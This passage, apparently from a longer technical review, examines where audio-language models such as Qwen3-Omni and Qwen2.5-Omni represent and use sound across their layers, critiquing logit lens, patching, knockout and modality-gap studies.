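Fan and colleagues tested what sound adds in Qwen3-Omni by giving the model each clip in two forms, as audio and as a caption the model had written itself. The question and answer options were the same for both. A caption can keep the words and events of a recording while losing the tone of voice, and these captions were meant to leave out emotion.

Given the audio of an animal roaring, the model answered "lion", and the word was readable across the middle layers. When it was given the caption instead, it answered "wolf", and "lion" was hardly readable except where it was printed as an answer option. In another clip, the lens showed "priest" in the audio run but only "father" in the caption run. For a sarcastic voice, "frustration" was readable, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the caption.

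Among the 27 clips where the two runs disagreed, the lens found the right speaker role in 24 of the audio runs (88.9%) and 19 of the caption runs (70.4%). Even if the caption run never found a role that the audio run missed, a two-sided exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. Selecting these clips makes the result even harder to generalise, because they are the ones where the sound is most likely to matter.

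Fan and colleagues also report that 33 of the 39 emotions and attitudes they read from the audio were missing from the caption readings. This is weak evidence that text loses them, because the captions were supposed to omit emotion. The count also leaves out any emotions found only in the caption run.

The difference in accuracy is better supported. On the 1,000 clips of MMAU-mini, the model was 7.6 percentage points more accurate when it answered from audio than from its own captions, and 11.1 points more accurate on non-speech sounds. This difference is too large to be a sampling accident, and it doesn't depend on the logit lens. But it reflects everything the captions leave out, including ordinary details that longer captions would have kept, and the largest reported gain isn't about voices. It also doesn't identify a layer. The readings in this comparison come from the middle band, so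 they show that a role or mood can be readable there in selected clips, but not where it first becomes readable.

The model can also do worse when it hears a question than when it reads it. In a spoken version of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the voice adds nothing useful to the words. Fan and colleagues took 87 questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly in writing and wrongly in speech. The right answer was readable in the middle layers for 83% of the written versions and 62% of the spoken ones. Choosing questions this way favours text, just as the other comparison probably favours audio. In some of the spoken cases, the right answer ranked first in the middle layers, but the model still garbled it in its output.

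## Do speech, text and images share a representation in the middle layers?

If a model turned a spoken question and its written form into the same hidden states, it would give the same answer to both. Qwen3-Omni sometimes answers spoken TriviaQA questions differently from written ones, so either speech and text never reach a common form, or they do and the answers diverge anyway. Which of these is true matters for the dispute over 12% and 86%, because a sound that shares a common form with text in the middle layers is in some sense readable there, even if the logit lens doesn't decode it into a word until much later.

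### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, does most of its processing there, and converts the result into the required output at the end. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses.

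The hypothesis makes two testable claims. The first is that inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states. For a recording of a duck, the state should be closer to that of the written label "duck quacking" than to that of an unrelated label such as "playing cello":

$$\cos(h_{\text{clip}}, h_{\text{label}}) > \cos(h_{\text{clip}}, h_{\text{unrelated}})$$

The unrelated label is needed because hidden states have a large component in common, so almost any two of them can look similar.

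The second claim is that the shared space is tied to the language that dominates the model's training. When Llama-3 processed 1,000 Chinese passages, the logit lens could identify neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation in the early layers. In layers 17 to 31, it gave the English word a much higher probability than the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern reversed.

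BLOOM, whose training data had no clearly dominant language, is the most useful case for audio. Translations of the same sentence had similar states in its middle layers, as in the other models, but the top logit lens tokens there were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. A model can therefore have a shared space that the logit lens doesn't translate into meaningful tokens.

Even in text, English dominates some models and some kinds of words more than others. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. It appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which supports many more languages. In Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, it appeared often for nouns and verbs and rarely for words such as "the". If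 audio works the same way, the names of sounds should be among the easiest things to read, and a model trained on a lot of Chinese might well represent some of them in Chinese, as Qwen3-Omni seems to.

### Turning a mammal into something else

For sound, Wu and colleagues tested SALMONN, which has a Whisper encoder, on 1,000 ten-second clips from VGGSound, a collection of labelled recordings. In the intermediate layers, the hidden states for a clip were more similar to those for its own label than to those for other labels. The logit lens also gave the words in the right label a higher average probability than the words in a random one.

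These comparisons don't show that SALMONN's decoder creates the shared space. The encoder and adapter may have helped create it, since Ògúnrèmí and colleagues found that many of the vectors entering the decoder already lie near English words related to the speech. Their evidence concerns speech, though, and most VGGSound labels describe other sounds.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a written word could change how the model treats a sound. They used 1,000 animal sounds and asked "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they changed the hidden states by

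$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})$$

where $u_{\text{old}}$ is the output-projection row for the animal in the recording, $u_{\text{new}}$ is the row for another animal, and $c$ sets the strength. If the recording was of a dog, for example, they might subtract "dog" and add "duck". As $c$ increased, the model became more likely to answer "No" for mammals turned into other animals, and "Yes" for the reverse.

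Neither "duck" nor "dog" answers the question, so the model has to use the inserted animal to work out the answer rather than just repeat it. The answer also changes in both directions, which rules out a general push towards "Yes". A further control would be to replace the dog with another mammal, which should not change the answer.

The experiment is weaker evidence about depth. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, a vector inserted at layer 13 can persist into much later layers. SALMONN may use the word "duck" only in those later layers, where states are closer to the output vocabulary. One could test this by removing the inserted vector after a few layers and checking whether the answer still changes.

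### Are image positions readable earlier than the logit lens suggests?

Vision-language models raise the same problem as audio, because they also give a text model input positions that don't contain words. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image positions in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and found that these positions became easier to read as words in later layers.

Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA images of a single colour, which left little doubt about what each image position should represent, but the colour's name was the top token at only a little over 20% of image positions in the best intermediate layer. Their prompt asked about the colour before the image appeared, which may have made colour words more likely, although they used the word "white" as a baseline.

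The lens did even worse on Chameleon, another vision-language model. It gave the name of the object in a part of a picture a higher probability than a random object's name in only one middle layer, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. But Wu and colleagues could still change which colours the model named in images with two colours. They replaced the states for one colour with the output-projection row for a third colour's name. At the best starting layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one in over 80% of cases.

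The result shows that Chameleon can use an English word in place of an image state. But the researchers overwrote the image states in every layer from the starting layer onwards, so the result doesn't show that Chameleon's own image states resemble that word.

*LatentLens*, by Krojer and colleagues, tests whether the logit lens understates how early images become readable. Comparing image states with stored text states made almost three times as many image positions readable as the logit lens did. Even at the input, image states most resembled text states from the middle layers, so they seem to start out in a form that text representations reach only after several layers.

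If the same is true of audio, the names that Selvakumar and colleagues find in the last five layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B could appear in much earlier layers with a different lens. Sternberg and colleagues' results on speech give this some support. In their interleaved Qwen2.5-3B model, the latent lens recovered far more words than the logit lens from synthesised speech, but almost the same number from natural speech. That model also receives discrete speech units, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how Qwen2.5-Omni processes a sound such as a bark.

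### A workspace for concepts that the model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues make the more specific claim that verbalizable representations in the middle layers form a "global workspace" (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026). The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available to many brain processes at once, but their claim concerns only how models use information.

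In Fan and colleagues' summary, the account says that a small set of hidden representations corresponds to concepts the model can put into words ("verbalizable" concepts). The model uses these representations in its internal reasoning, passes them on to later processing, and draws on them selectively. Gurnee and colleagues map them with the Jacobian lens. On this account, the early layers process the input, the layers from about 35% to 80% of depth hold the verbalizable concepts, and the remaining layers prepare the output. The tests covered text, code and images, but not audio.

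Extending this account to audio would take more than finding a readable word in the middle layers. Suppose a model is given a recording of a roar, and "lion" is readable at 40% of its depth. The same representation should help the model answer several questions, such as what the animal is, whether it is a mammal and where it lives. If we change "lion" to "wolf" in the middle layers, all of the answers should then fit a wolf. Wu and colleagues' experiment with mammals comes close to this test, but it used only one question and a different model.

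Selective use of a concept is harder to test at Qwen3-Omni's audio positions, because the states there are the same whatever question follows. If the model uses "lion" to answer a question about animals but not one about train times, the difference can appear only at later positions. The readings Fan and colleagues report at the audio positions can therefore support the claim that concepts are verbalizable, but can't show that the model selects among them.

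The results also don't clearly single out the middle layers, since the advantage of the real recording over a mismatched one is largest in the late layers. One of the associations that Fan and colleagues report, the Chinese word for tiger, appears at around 92% of depth, where we would expect the model to be preparing its output under the three-band account. That is a single example, but anyone proposing a strict division into three bands would have to explain readings like it.

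### Where speech and text become similar

The best evidence on speech in a Qwen-Omni model comes from Hsu and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same questions as speech and as text. They matched the audio positions to the written tokens in order, then used CKA to compare how the two sets of hidden states were arranged. They compared every pair of layers, so speech at layer 5 could match text at layer 15, for example.

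Speech representations in the decoder's input and first nine layers weren't similar to text representations at any layer. From layer 10 to layer 21 (36% to 75% of depth), they were similar to those in a broad range of text layers. In the last seven layers, several neighbouring speech layers often matched the same text layer best. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose about 0.1 more in the middle layers when speech was matched to the correct text positions than when the researchers shuffled those positions.

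A comparison of whole questions, using one state per question and no matching of positions, gave much less clear results. Across two models and two benchmarks, only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a broad knowledge test, met all the criteria for a better match between the right pairs than the wrong ones. So the similarity in the middle layers is fairly well supported for the sequence of words within a question, but not for the meaning of the whole question.

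A linear probe gives a better idea of the layer at which meaning becomes available. The probe's task was to identify which of 34 subjects a SpeechMMLU question came from.

| Input | Decoder input | Layer 10 (36%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 13% | 71% |
| Text | 48% | 70% |

After layer 10, the probe's accuracy stayed between 60% and 70% for both spoken and written questions, compared with 2.9% by chance. About a third of the way through the decoder, the subject of a spoken question is therefore as easy to decode as that of a written one. The probe doesn't have to recover individual words, but the result makes it unlikely that Qwen2.5-Omni works out what speech is about only in its last few layers.

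It also suggests that the image result from *LatentLens* may not hold for speech in the very first layers. Image states in those layers already resembled text states from the middle layers, whereas speech in Qwen2.5-Omni did not resemble text at any layer and revealed much less about its subject than text did. However, the measures differ, and a single audio position could lie near the right word even if the overall arrangement of positions doesn't match that of text.

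Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, found a different curve. They built eight speech models from four text models, using a Whisper encoder and a small adapter, and averaged the hidden states over each spoken or written question. The cosine similarity between the averages rose steadily with depth in all eight. So did the Euclidean distance, which may seem contradictory but isn't:

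$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\cos(x,y)$$

Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance between speech and text vectors as the two diverging in magnitude, but the distance would also grow if both became longer at the same rate. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 are 10 apart. If both grow to length 100 and their cosine rises to 0.9, they are about 45 apart, even though their directions are more similar.

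| Work | Comparison | Most similar at |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, SALMONN | a sound and its label, minus unrelated labels | intermediate layers |
| Hsu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | arrangement of positions in speech and text | 36–75% of depth |
| Mousavi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | a moment of speech and the right word in its transcript | 79% of depth |
| Xiang and colleagues, eight models | average direction of speech and text | the deepest layers |

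The baseline may explain why the last row differs from the first. Wu and colleagues subtract the similarity of unrelated pairs, whereas Xiang and colleagues use the plain cosine similarity. If all hidden states point in increasingly similar directions towards the final layers, the plain cosine similarity will rise even for unrelated pairs, such as a spoken question about Canada and a written one about bananas.

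### Why do spoken questions still get worse answers?

The modality gap is the difference in accuracy between written and spoken versions of the same questions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it was 3.3 percentage points on SpeechMMLU, where the model scored 73.5% on written questions, and 12.8 points on four reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 72.7% on written questions. More than three-quarters of the gap on the reasoning tasks came from one of them, Web of Lies, in which the model has to work out who is telling the truth when people make claims about each other. It answered 89.6% of the written questions correctly but 52.0% of the spoken ones, close to the 50% it would get by guessing.

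In this task, questions with similar representations can have different answers. Take "Ana lies. Ben says Ana tells the truth. Does Ben tell the truth?" Changing "Ana lies" to "Ana tells the truth" would reverse the answer but leave most of what a similarity measure picks up unchanged. A model can therefore represent the topic and nearly all the words of a spoken question much as it does in text, yet lose the one relation that decides the answer.

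Hsu and colleagues traced the answer through the layers with a margin, the probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one:

$$m^{l} = q^{l}_{\text{right}} - \max_{c \neq \text{right}} q^{l}_{c}$$

Here $q^l_c$ is the probability that the logit lens gives for answer $c$ after layer $l$, counting only the possible answers. For 233 questions that the model answered correctly from text but not from speech, the margin over the last six layers was 0.135 higher for text on average. For 107 questions that it answered correctly from speech but not from text, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech.

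Hsu and colleagues conclude that the two versions diverge late, after their representations have become similar. But some late difference is almost guaranteed, because they grouped the questions by which version the model answered correctly. The margins could also have looked alike in earlier layers because the lens can't yet read either answer there. If the model confused Ana with Ben at layer 15, the mistake might become visible only at layer 23, where it turns into a wrong "Yes" or "No".

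One possible cause is how the answer position gathers information. In layers 23 to 28, 90% of its attention was spread over 3.7 times as many positions when the question was spoken. This is partly because speech takes up more positions, so Hsu and colleagues changed the attention while keeping the input fixed. Concentrating it on fewer audio positions in these layers made the model favour one answer over the other more strongly, but only by 0.008 to 0.033 logits. An increase of 0.033 logits raises an answer's probability from 50% to 50.8%. The change also didn't depend on which answer was right, so the spread of attention doesn't explain much of the gap.

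Shortening the speech had a larger effect. Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected the model's answers to 113 of the 233 questions it had got right in writing but not in speech. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions rose by only 2.2 points, however, so at least 91 other answers must have changed from right to wrong. On many questions, the right answer and a wrong one seem to have been nearly tied.

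Making speech states more like text states doesn't reliably improve accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues gave the speech states at the decoder's input the same means and standard deviations as text, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. Xiang and colleagues gave speech states the same length as their matching text states, which lowered accuracy in seven of eight tests.

Changing the direction of the states worked better. Xiang and colleagues found the three audio positions that matched the written question worst and turned the states at those positions to point the same way as the text.

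| Model and training | Written | Spoken | Spoken, three positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 43.6% | 33.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, small additions only | 47.9% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 41.1% | 36.5% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, small additions only | 53.2% | 45.8% | 49.2% |

Three of the four models improved after the intervention, but it also gave them information from the correct transcript. In one example, the model misheard "Brittany" as "Britain" and answered correctly afterward. This corrected a misheard word, but doesn't show that a correctly heard word was in the wrong form. A few other corrections are more interesting because the model had understood the topic but still given the wrong fact.

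Xiang and colleagues also found that models with more similar speech and text representations had smaller gaps, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.75 for cosine similarity. But each data point was a training checkpoint, and training increased the similarity while reducing the gap, so the correlation may largely reflect how long each model had trained. In one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap shrank from 33.5 points after 2,000 steps to 15.6 after 10,000.

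Weak similarity between speech and text does not always come with a large accuracy gap between them. Hsu and colleagues found only weak similarity in Qwen2-Audio, where the gap was 43 points on SpeechMMLU but just 2.2 points on the reasoning tasks. The gap on the reasoning tasks is probably small because the model can barely do them even in text, so it has little accuracy to lose with speech.

According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), several newer methods train a model to give the same output probabilities for speech as for the matching text. These methods don't require choosing which hidden states should match, and a model could meet the training goal without representing speech and text alike in the middle layers.

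### Separate circuits, and what each account predicts for a bark

*Same Task, Different Circuits*, a study of vision-language models by Nikankin and colleagues, makes the main argument against an early shared space. They argue that models largely use different circuits (the components a model relies on for a task) for the same task in images and in text. They also argue that image states come to resemble text states only in later layers, too late for other positions to make full use of them. Copying the later image states back into earlier layers narrowed the accuracy gap between image and text tasks, which supports this explanation.

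Speech in Qwen2.5-Omni doesn't fit the second part well, since it becomes similar to text from 36% of the way through the layers. The evidence on circuits is less clear. Hsu and colleagues compared what each layer adds to the hidden states for speech and for text. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between additions from the same layer and 0.03 between additions from different layers. This suggests that a layer does related work on both inputs. But each layer may also add something constant whatever the input, which would raise the similarity, and separate circuits for speech and text can use different attention heads within the same layer.

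The accounts make different predictions for a bark:

| Account | What should happen at the audio positions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic hub | The bark is closer to "dog barking" in text than to other labels in the middle layers, even if the logit lens can't read it | Compare the states with stored text at every layer |
| Global workspace | "Dog" is readable between about 35% and 80% of depth and available for different questions | Replace "dog" with "duck" in those layers and ask several questions |
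| Separate circuits | The bark resembles text only in late layers | Copy late audio states into earlier layers and see whether answers improve |

The names that Selvakumar and colleagues found in the late layers fit the third row most easily, but they don't rule out the first. If the states for their clip of someone typing were already closest to the written phrase "typing on a keyboard" at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, that would favour a semantic hub. If the nearest text were still unrelated to typing at layer 30, the model would probably be linking the sound to its name only in the late layers, as the logit lens suggests.

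## At which layers does the model use what it has heard?

The model's representation of a sound can resemble that of its written name at layer 15 but not affect the answer until layer 30, or at all. Three groups intervened on the Qwen-Omni models as they answered multiple-choice questions, and found that the answers no longer depended on the audio positions in roughly the last fifth of the layers. A fourth group asked for captions instead and found that the last layers matter most.

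### Putting the sound back into a silent run

Fan and colleagues used activation patching on ten clips that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly only when it had the sound. They copied the audio states from the run with the real sound into a run with a zeroed spectrogram, one band of layers at a time.

| Patched band | Clips answered correctly again | Share of the lost lead recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early (below 35% of depth) | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
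| Middle (35–79%) | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late (above 79%) | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 higher than a wrong answer's with the real sound and 2 lower with the zeroed sound. The middle patch would then raise it to about 3.3 higher, while the late patch would leave it 1.7 lower.

Patching at an early layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, because it restores the recording near the start and all later layers can use it. Its success doesn't show that the early layers did anything with the sound.

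In the middle patch, the question and answer positions could attend only to the states of a silent clip during the first third of the layers. Patching in the real states after that still restored nine answers, so the model can pick up what it needs after 35% of depth. In a normal run it may pick up some of it earlier, because the sound is available from the start.

The late patch fails even though the audio positions hold the real states in those layers. Later positions may no longer use information from the audio positions, or they may still use it when the wrong answer's lead is already too large to overcome. The recovery of only 4.8% favours the first explanation, since a substantial late contribution should have narrowed the gap. But with only ten clips, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%.

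Fan and colleagues also left the audio positions silent and patched the text positions in the middle band. This restored nine of the ten answers, so by layer 38 at the latest, the text positions contain enough information about the sound to answer the question. If the patch included the answer position, it may have worked partly by copying the answer itself.

### Deleting one layer at a time

Fan and colleagues also bypassed each of the 48 layers in turn and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Bypassing layer 0 lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points. Bypassing any interior layer lowered it by no more than 10 points, or four clips, and the average drop within each band, excluding layer 0, was within one point of zero.

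They then followed the clip about the Kennedy assassination in more detail. When they deleted layer 0 or layer 1, the word "assassination" no longer became readable at the audio positions. When they deleted layer 47, the model no longer produced a valid answer. The answer, "Dallas", still became readable whichever single layer they deleted. Fan and colleagues conclude that the first layers take in the sound, the last layer outputs the answer, and the processing in between is spread over many layers.

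The conclusion about the interior layers is reasonable, although neighbouring layers can compensate for a missing one. The conclusion about layer 0 is less secure because bypassing a layer also removes it for the text positions, so the 65-point loss may come from damage to the written question. Bypassing layer 0 while the model answers text-only questions would show how much of the loss is due to audio.

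### From the sound to the question, and from the question to the answer

*From Senses to Decisions* used attention knockout to trace the path from the recording to the answer. The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. The paper repeated the analysis on the 7B version and on two sizes of Video-SALMONN2 Plus, another audio-visual model. The test questions came from AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about people talking in videos. One asks what the man in the blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket, so the model has to find that moment in the picture and then use the sound.

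The researchers blocked one path at a time in a window of seven layers, moved the window up the stack, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.72, for example, gives −10%.

Information from the audio and video reached the answer position indirectly, through the question. Blocking attention from the question to the audio and video positions lowered the probability when done in the middle layers, and blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered it when done in the late layers. Blocking attention from the answer position directly to the audio and video had almost no effect at any depth. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that information in Qwen3-Omni travels mainly through the prompt.

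Within the question, information collected at the letter of the correct option. Some came directly from the recording and the video, and some passed through the wording of the question first. Information then passed from that letter to the answer position.

How much the audio contributed depended on the task. For questions about what someone said, or whether someone spoke at all, the model used both sound and picture. For questions about who spoke most quietly, it relied mainly on the picture, because the answer options describe people by their glasses or hair. Audio contributed little on three kinds of question from VideoMME, a benchmark where most answers are visible.

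The audio positions hardly needed to exchange information with each other, probably because the encoder had already mixed information from neighbouring moments. They took in information from the video on questions that required close matching of sound and picture. Less information flowed from audio to video, probably because each chunk's pictures come before its audio.

The order of the input also determines how far into the layers the model uses a recording. In AV-Odyssey, a set of matching tasks, a prompt might contain four pictures of instruments, then a question, and then the recording to match. With this order, the audio positions collected information from the pictures and the question in the middle layers, and the answer position drew on them in the late layers. The model has therefore finished using the audio by the late layers only when the audio comes before the question. Gemma-4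 12B puts its audio last, so its audio positions might stay important into later layers too.

SpiritLM, another speech model, may also collect information at one point in the sequence. Modica and Landin (2025), in *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, corrupted factual prompts to the model and restored one state at a time. In a spoken prompt about who developed Windows Media Player, the strongest effect came late, at the marker where the sequence switches from speech to text, and the effect at the product's name was weaker. This pattern comes from a single prompt. The average over 70 spoken prompts also showed an effect at the end of the name, though it was much smaller than in written prompts.

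### High attention, no information

Attention weights take less compute to measure than knockouts, but in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B they don't show where information flows. In the multiple-choice runs, the answer position's attention to audio and video falls with depth, but its attention to video jumps at layer 31 and stays high through the last layer.

*From Senses to Decisions* traces the jump to attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention but supply little information. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position holds information useful to that head. The sinks in the video were mostly the first position of a frame. Their hidden states had much larger norms than the others, and their largest values were in the same three coordinates as those of a known sink in the system prompt.

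The researchers then blocked attention to these positions in layers 31 to 35:

| Blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Answer position from video | 42.24% |
| All text from video | 42.31% |
| All text from video and audio | 42.52% |

Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy could have fallen by about 17 points, but it did not fall. For these questions, neither sound nor picture needs to reach the text in the last five layers.

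Attention in early layers is also a poor guide to which tokens are worth keeping. In *Stage-adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-modal LLMs*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing which audio and video tokens to keep in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Choosing by attention in an early layer gave a lower average score over six benchmarks than choosing at random before the first layer. With 35% of the tokens kept, the scores were 49.3 for attention and 49.9 for random choice. With 15% kept, they were 43.7 and 47.0.

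### After which layer can one throw the audio away?

If the question positions already hold the audio information needed by a certain layer, deleting the audio positions above that layer should not change the output. This is a stricter test than blocking a window of layers, because the information cannot get through in a later layer.

Xin and colleagues removed audio and video positions from a chosen layer upwards in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and OmniVinci-9B, and measured accuracy on WorldSense, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. Accuracy collapsed when removal started in the first half of the layers. The loss shrank quickly as the starting point moved from 50% to 80% of depth, and there was almost none beyond about 80%. All three models showed this pattern, although they differ in size and number of layers.

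In Qwen3-Omni, 80% of depth is around layer 38, and Fan and colleagues' patches failed in the late band, which begins at layer 39. Patching in real audio states this late can't bring back a lost answer, and the removal shows that the model doesn't need them to keep a correct one.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, *From Senses to Decisions* discarded the audio and video after layer 26, at 72% of the model's depth, and the question's wording, but not its answer options, after layer 29. On 1,047 WorldSense questions about videos shorter than a minute, accuracy rose from 45.75% to 46.23%, or five more correct answers. Discarding only the audio gave two more correct answers than discarding nothing.

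A benchmark average could hide a loss on the few questions that depend on sound. The 201 AV-SpeakerBench questions about what someone said are a better test, because the picture rarely reveals the words. Accuracy on them was 50.25% whether the model kept the audio throughout or lost it after layer 26. The evidence for other sounds is weaker. On about 100 AV-Odyssey questions about which of four recordings matches a picture of an animal, accuracy went from 38% to 39% when the researchers discarded the recordings after layer 25. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

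The same benchmark shows the effect of order again. When the item to be matched came after the question, the researchers kept that item until layer 31, 86% of the way through the model.

### Captions of videos with the wrong soundtrack

Selvakumar and colleagues asked for free descriptions because models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly through superficial patterns. They prompted Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to describe what it heard and, in windows of nine layers, blocked the generated words from attending to the audio or the video. A language model then scored the captions.

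With the original soundtracks, blocking the audio lowered this score by only about 10%, and so did blocking the video. The model seems to use the picture to infer much of what it should be hearing. If a dog is visible, the model can report barking with or without the sound.

With swapped soundtracks, the picture no longer helps. Blocking the audio now lowered the score gradually in the middle layers and severely in the final ones, by up to about 50% in relative terms. Blocking the video in the final layers had the opposite effect and recovered about 50%, which brought the score close to the level for original soundtracks. (It is unclear what the 50% refers to. Half as much again as the 23% reported for swapped soundtracks would be about 35%, still far below 60%. The baseline for this narrower prompt may have been higher, or the model may have regained half of the difference.)

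The gain is more persuasive than the loss. Any block disturbs the model, which may partly explain a loss, but that disturbance is unlikely to make a description of the sound more accurate. In the final layers, the picture seems to displace sounds that the model could otherwise have reported.

The effect was stronger in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and weaker in MiniCPM-o 2.6. In MiniCPM-o, blocking the video improved the description of the sound even when the soundtrack belonged to the video. Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that information passes across more than nine layers in this model, so blocking a single window of layers doesn't stop it.

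The same study reports that the generated words give 40–50% of their attention to audio in layers 0 to 5 and almost none afterwards. How can a block in the last layers then cost half the score? An average over heads and words can hide a rare but decisive transfer. Suppose one of 16 heads puts 80% of its attention on the audio while the model produces one word of a 40-word caption. The layer's average attention to audio is then

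$$\frac{0.8}{16 \times 40} \approx 0.1\%$$

but that word may be "typing". Low attention is therefore no better evidence of disuse than high attention is of use.

### Why does the picture win?

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the model inherited its preference for pictures. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes images but no sound. At each word of Qwen2.5-Omni's caption about the soundtrack, they gave the vision model the same video and the caption so far, and checked how it ranked the word Qwen2.5-Omni chose next. For words describing sounds, that word was the vision model's first choice in 66% of cases and among its top three in 85%.

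In one swapped clip, the video shows a helicopter flying over a city, while the audio contains a baby crying and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct", and the vision model also predicted those words. The two models' predictions diverged when the caption went on to mention a child speaking, as expected if that part came from the audio.

The 85% figure probably understates how much the model uses its audio. The comparison includes videos with their own soundtracks, where the picture and the sound suggest the same words. The vision model also receives the caption so far, and it can sensibly continue "the sound of a helicopter flying over a" without any video. Counting only the first word that names each sound, and only in the swapped clips, would give a fairer figure.

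InternOmni is a useful second case because its developers built it directly on a vision model, InternVL. In InternOmni, 71% of the sound words were InternVL's first choice. This is consistent with an inherited bias, although training data dominated by pictures could produce the same pattern.

The bias also seems to depend on the question. Selvakumar and colleagues report that on AVHBench, whose videos should lead models to report sounds that aren't there, models scored 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it. The video apparently misleads a model much less when the question names a particular sound than when the model has to decide what to mention.

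### Two answers from one model

Both the caption study and the multiple-choice study used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so model size and training can't explain why one finds late use of the audio and the other finds none.

| | Multiple choice | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Output | one option letter | free description |
| Soundtracks | original | original or swapped |
| Sounds | mainly speech | mainly other sounds |
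| Positions blocked from the audio | question, answer position | generated words |
| Window | 7 layers | 9 layers |
| Audio matters most in | middle layers | final layers |

*From Senses to Decisions* suggests that the late integration in captions may really be attention to sinks, but this doesn't fit the details well. The sinks appear at layer 31, whereas Selvakumar and colleagues saw attention to video rise from layer 15 to layer 30. More importantly, their claim of late integration also rests on captions that changed when they blocked the audio, and the sinks are in the video.

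The width of the window can explain a little. A nine-layer window centred on layer 30 blocks layers 26 to 34. If layer 26 is the last one that passes on the sound, the plot would show the loss at layer 30, four layers above where the transfer happened. But a window centred on layer 31 or above doesn't include layer 26, and the reported losses are greatest in the final layers. In the multiple-choice study's comparison of window widths on one task, seven and nine layers also gave similar curves.

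The choice of blocked positions doesn't resolve the conflict either. Both studies blocked the position that produces the output from attending directly to the audio. This made almost no difference when the output was an option letter, but it lowered the score by up to half for captions of swapped clips. The caption prompt could still attend to the audio throughout, so in both cases audio information could reach the output through the text, but for captions this wasn't enough to maintain the score.

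Mismatched soundtracks clearly matter, since the loss in captions was only about 10% without them, but they can't be the whole explanation. As in a swapped clip, the picture can't replace the sound when the question is about what someone said, yet the model didn't need the audio after layer 26 for those questions.

That leaves the form of the answer as the most likely main cause. A multiple-choice question lists the possibilities after the recording. As the model processes each option, it can combine that option with the matching evidence from the audio, so at the answer position it only has to pick the right letter. The prompt "Describe what you hear" is only a few tokens long and lists no options, and before the caption begins, nothing indicates whether the typing, the voice or the music will come up first. The model may therefore have to return to the recording for each word it generates.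 *AudioLens* offers some support for this explanation. It used prompts such as "The speaker's gender is", and there too, blocking the last position from the audio lowered accuracy in most cases.

This doesn't explain why the model returns to the recording in such late layers when it produces caption words. Perhaps it first has to predict from the preceding words that a sound comes next. The kind of sound might also matter, if the model needs more layers to form the name of a bark than to form a spoken word. To separate most of these possibilities, an experiment could give Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the swapped clips, ask once for a caption and once for a choice among four sounds, and block the audio only in layers 31 to 35.

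### Are the words in the last five layers too late?

The attention block in layers 31 to 35 covers exactly the layers in which Selvakumar and colleagues saw the names of sounds emerge at the audio positions. If "keyboard" first becomes readable after layer 31, another position can take it in only through attention in layers 32 to 35, and blocking that attention didn't change the multiple-choice answers. After layer 35, no further layer attends to the word, so it can't affect anything.

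When the audio comes before a multiple-choice question, a name that first appears this late therefore probably has no effect on the answer. The information the model uses must reach the question by about layer 26, five layers before the names become conspicuous. Either the model passes on information about the sound in a form that the logit lens doesn't decode as the sound's name, or the name is already present at a few positions that are easy to overlook. The late words may then be a by-product of the final layers, which process every position and have learned to turn hidden states into vocabulary tokens. They may do this at audio positions even though the model doesn't use the result.

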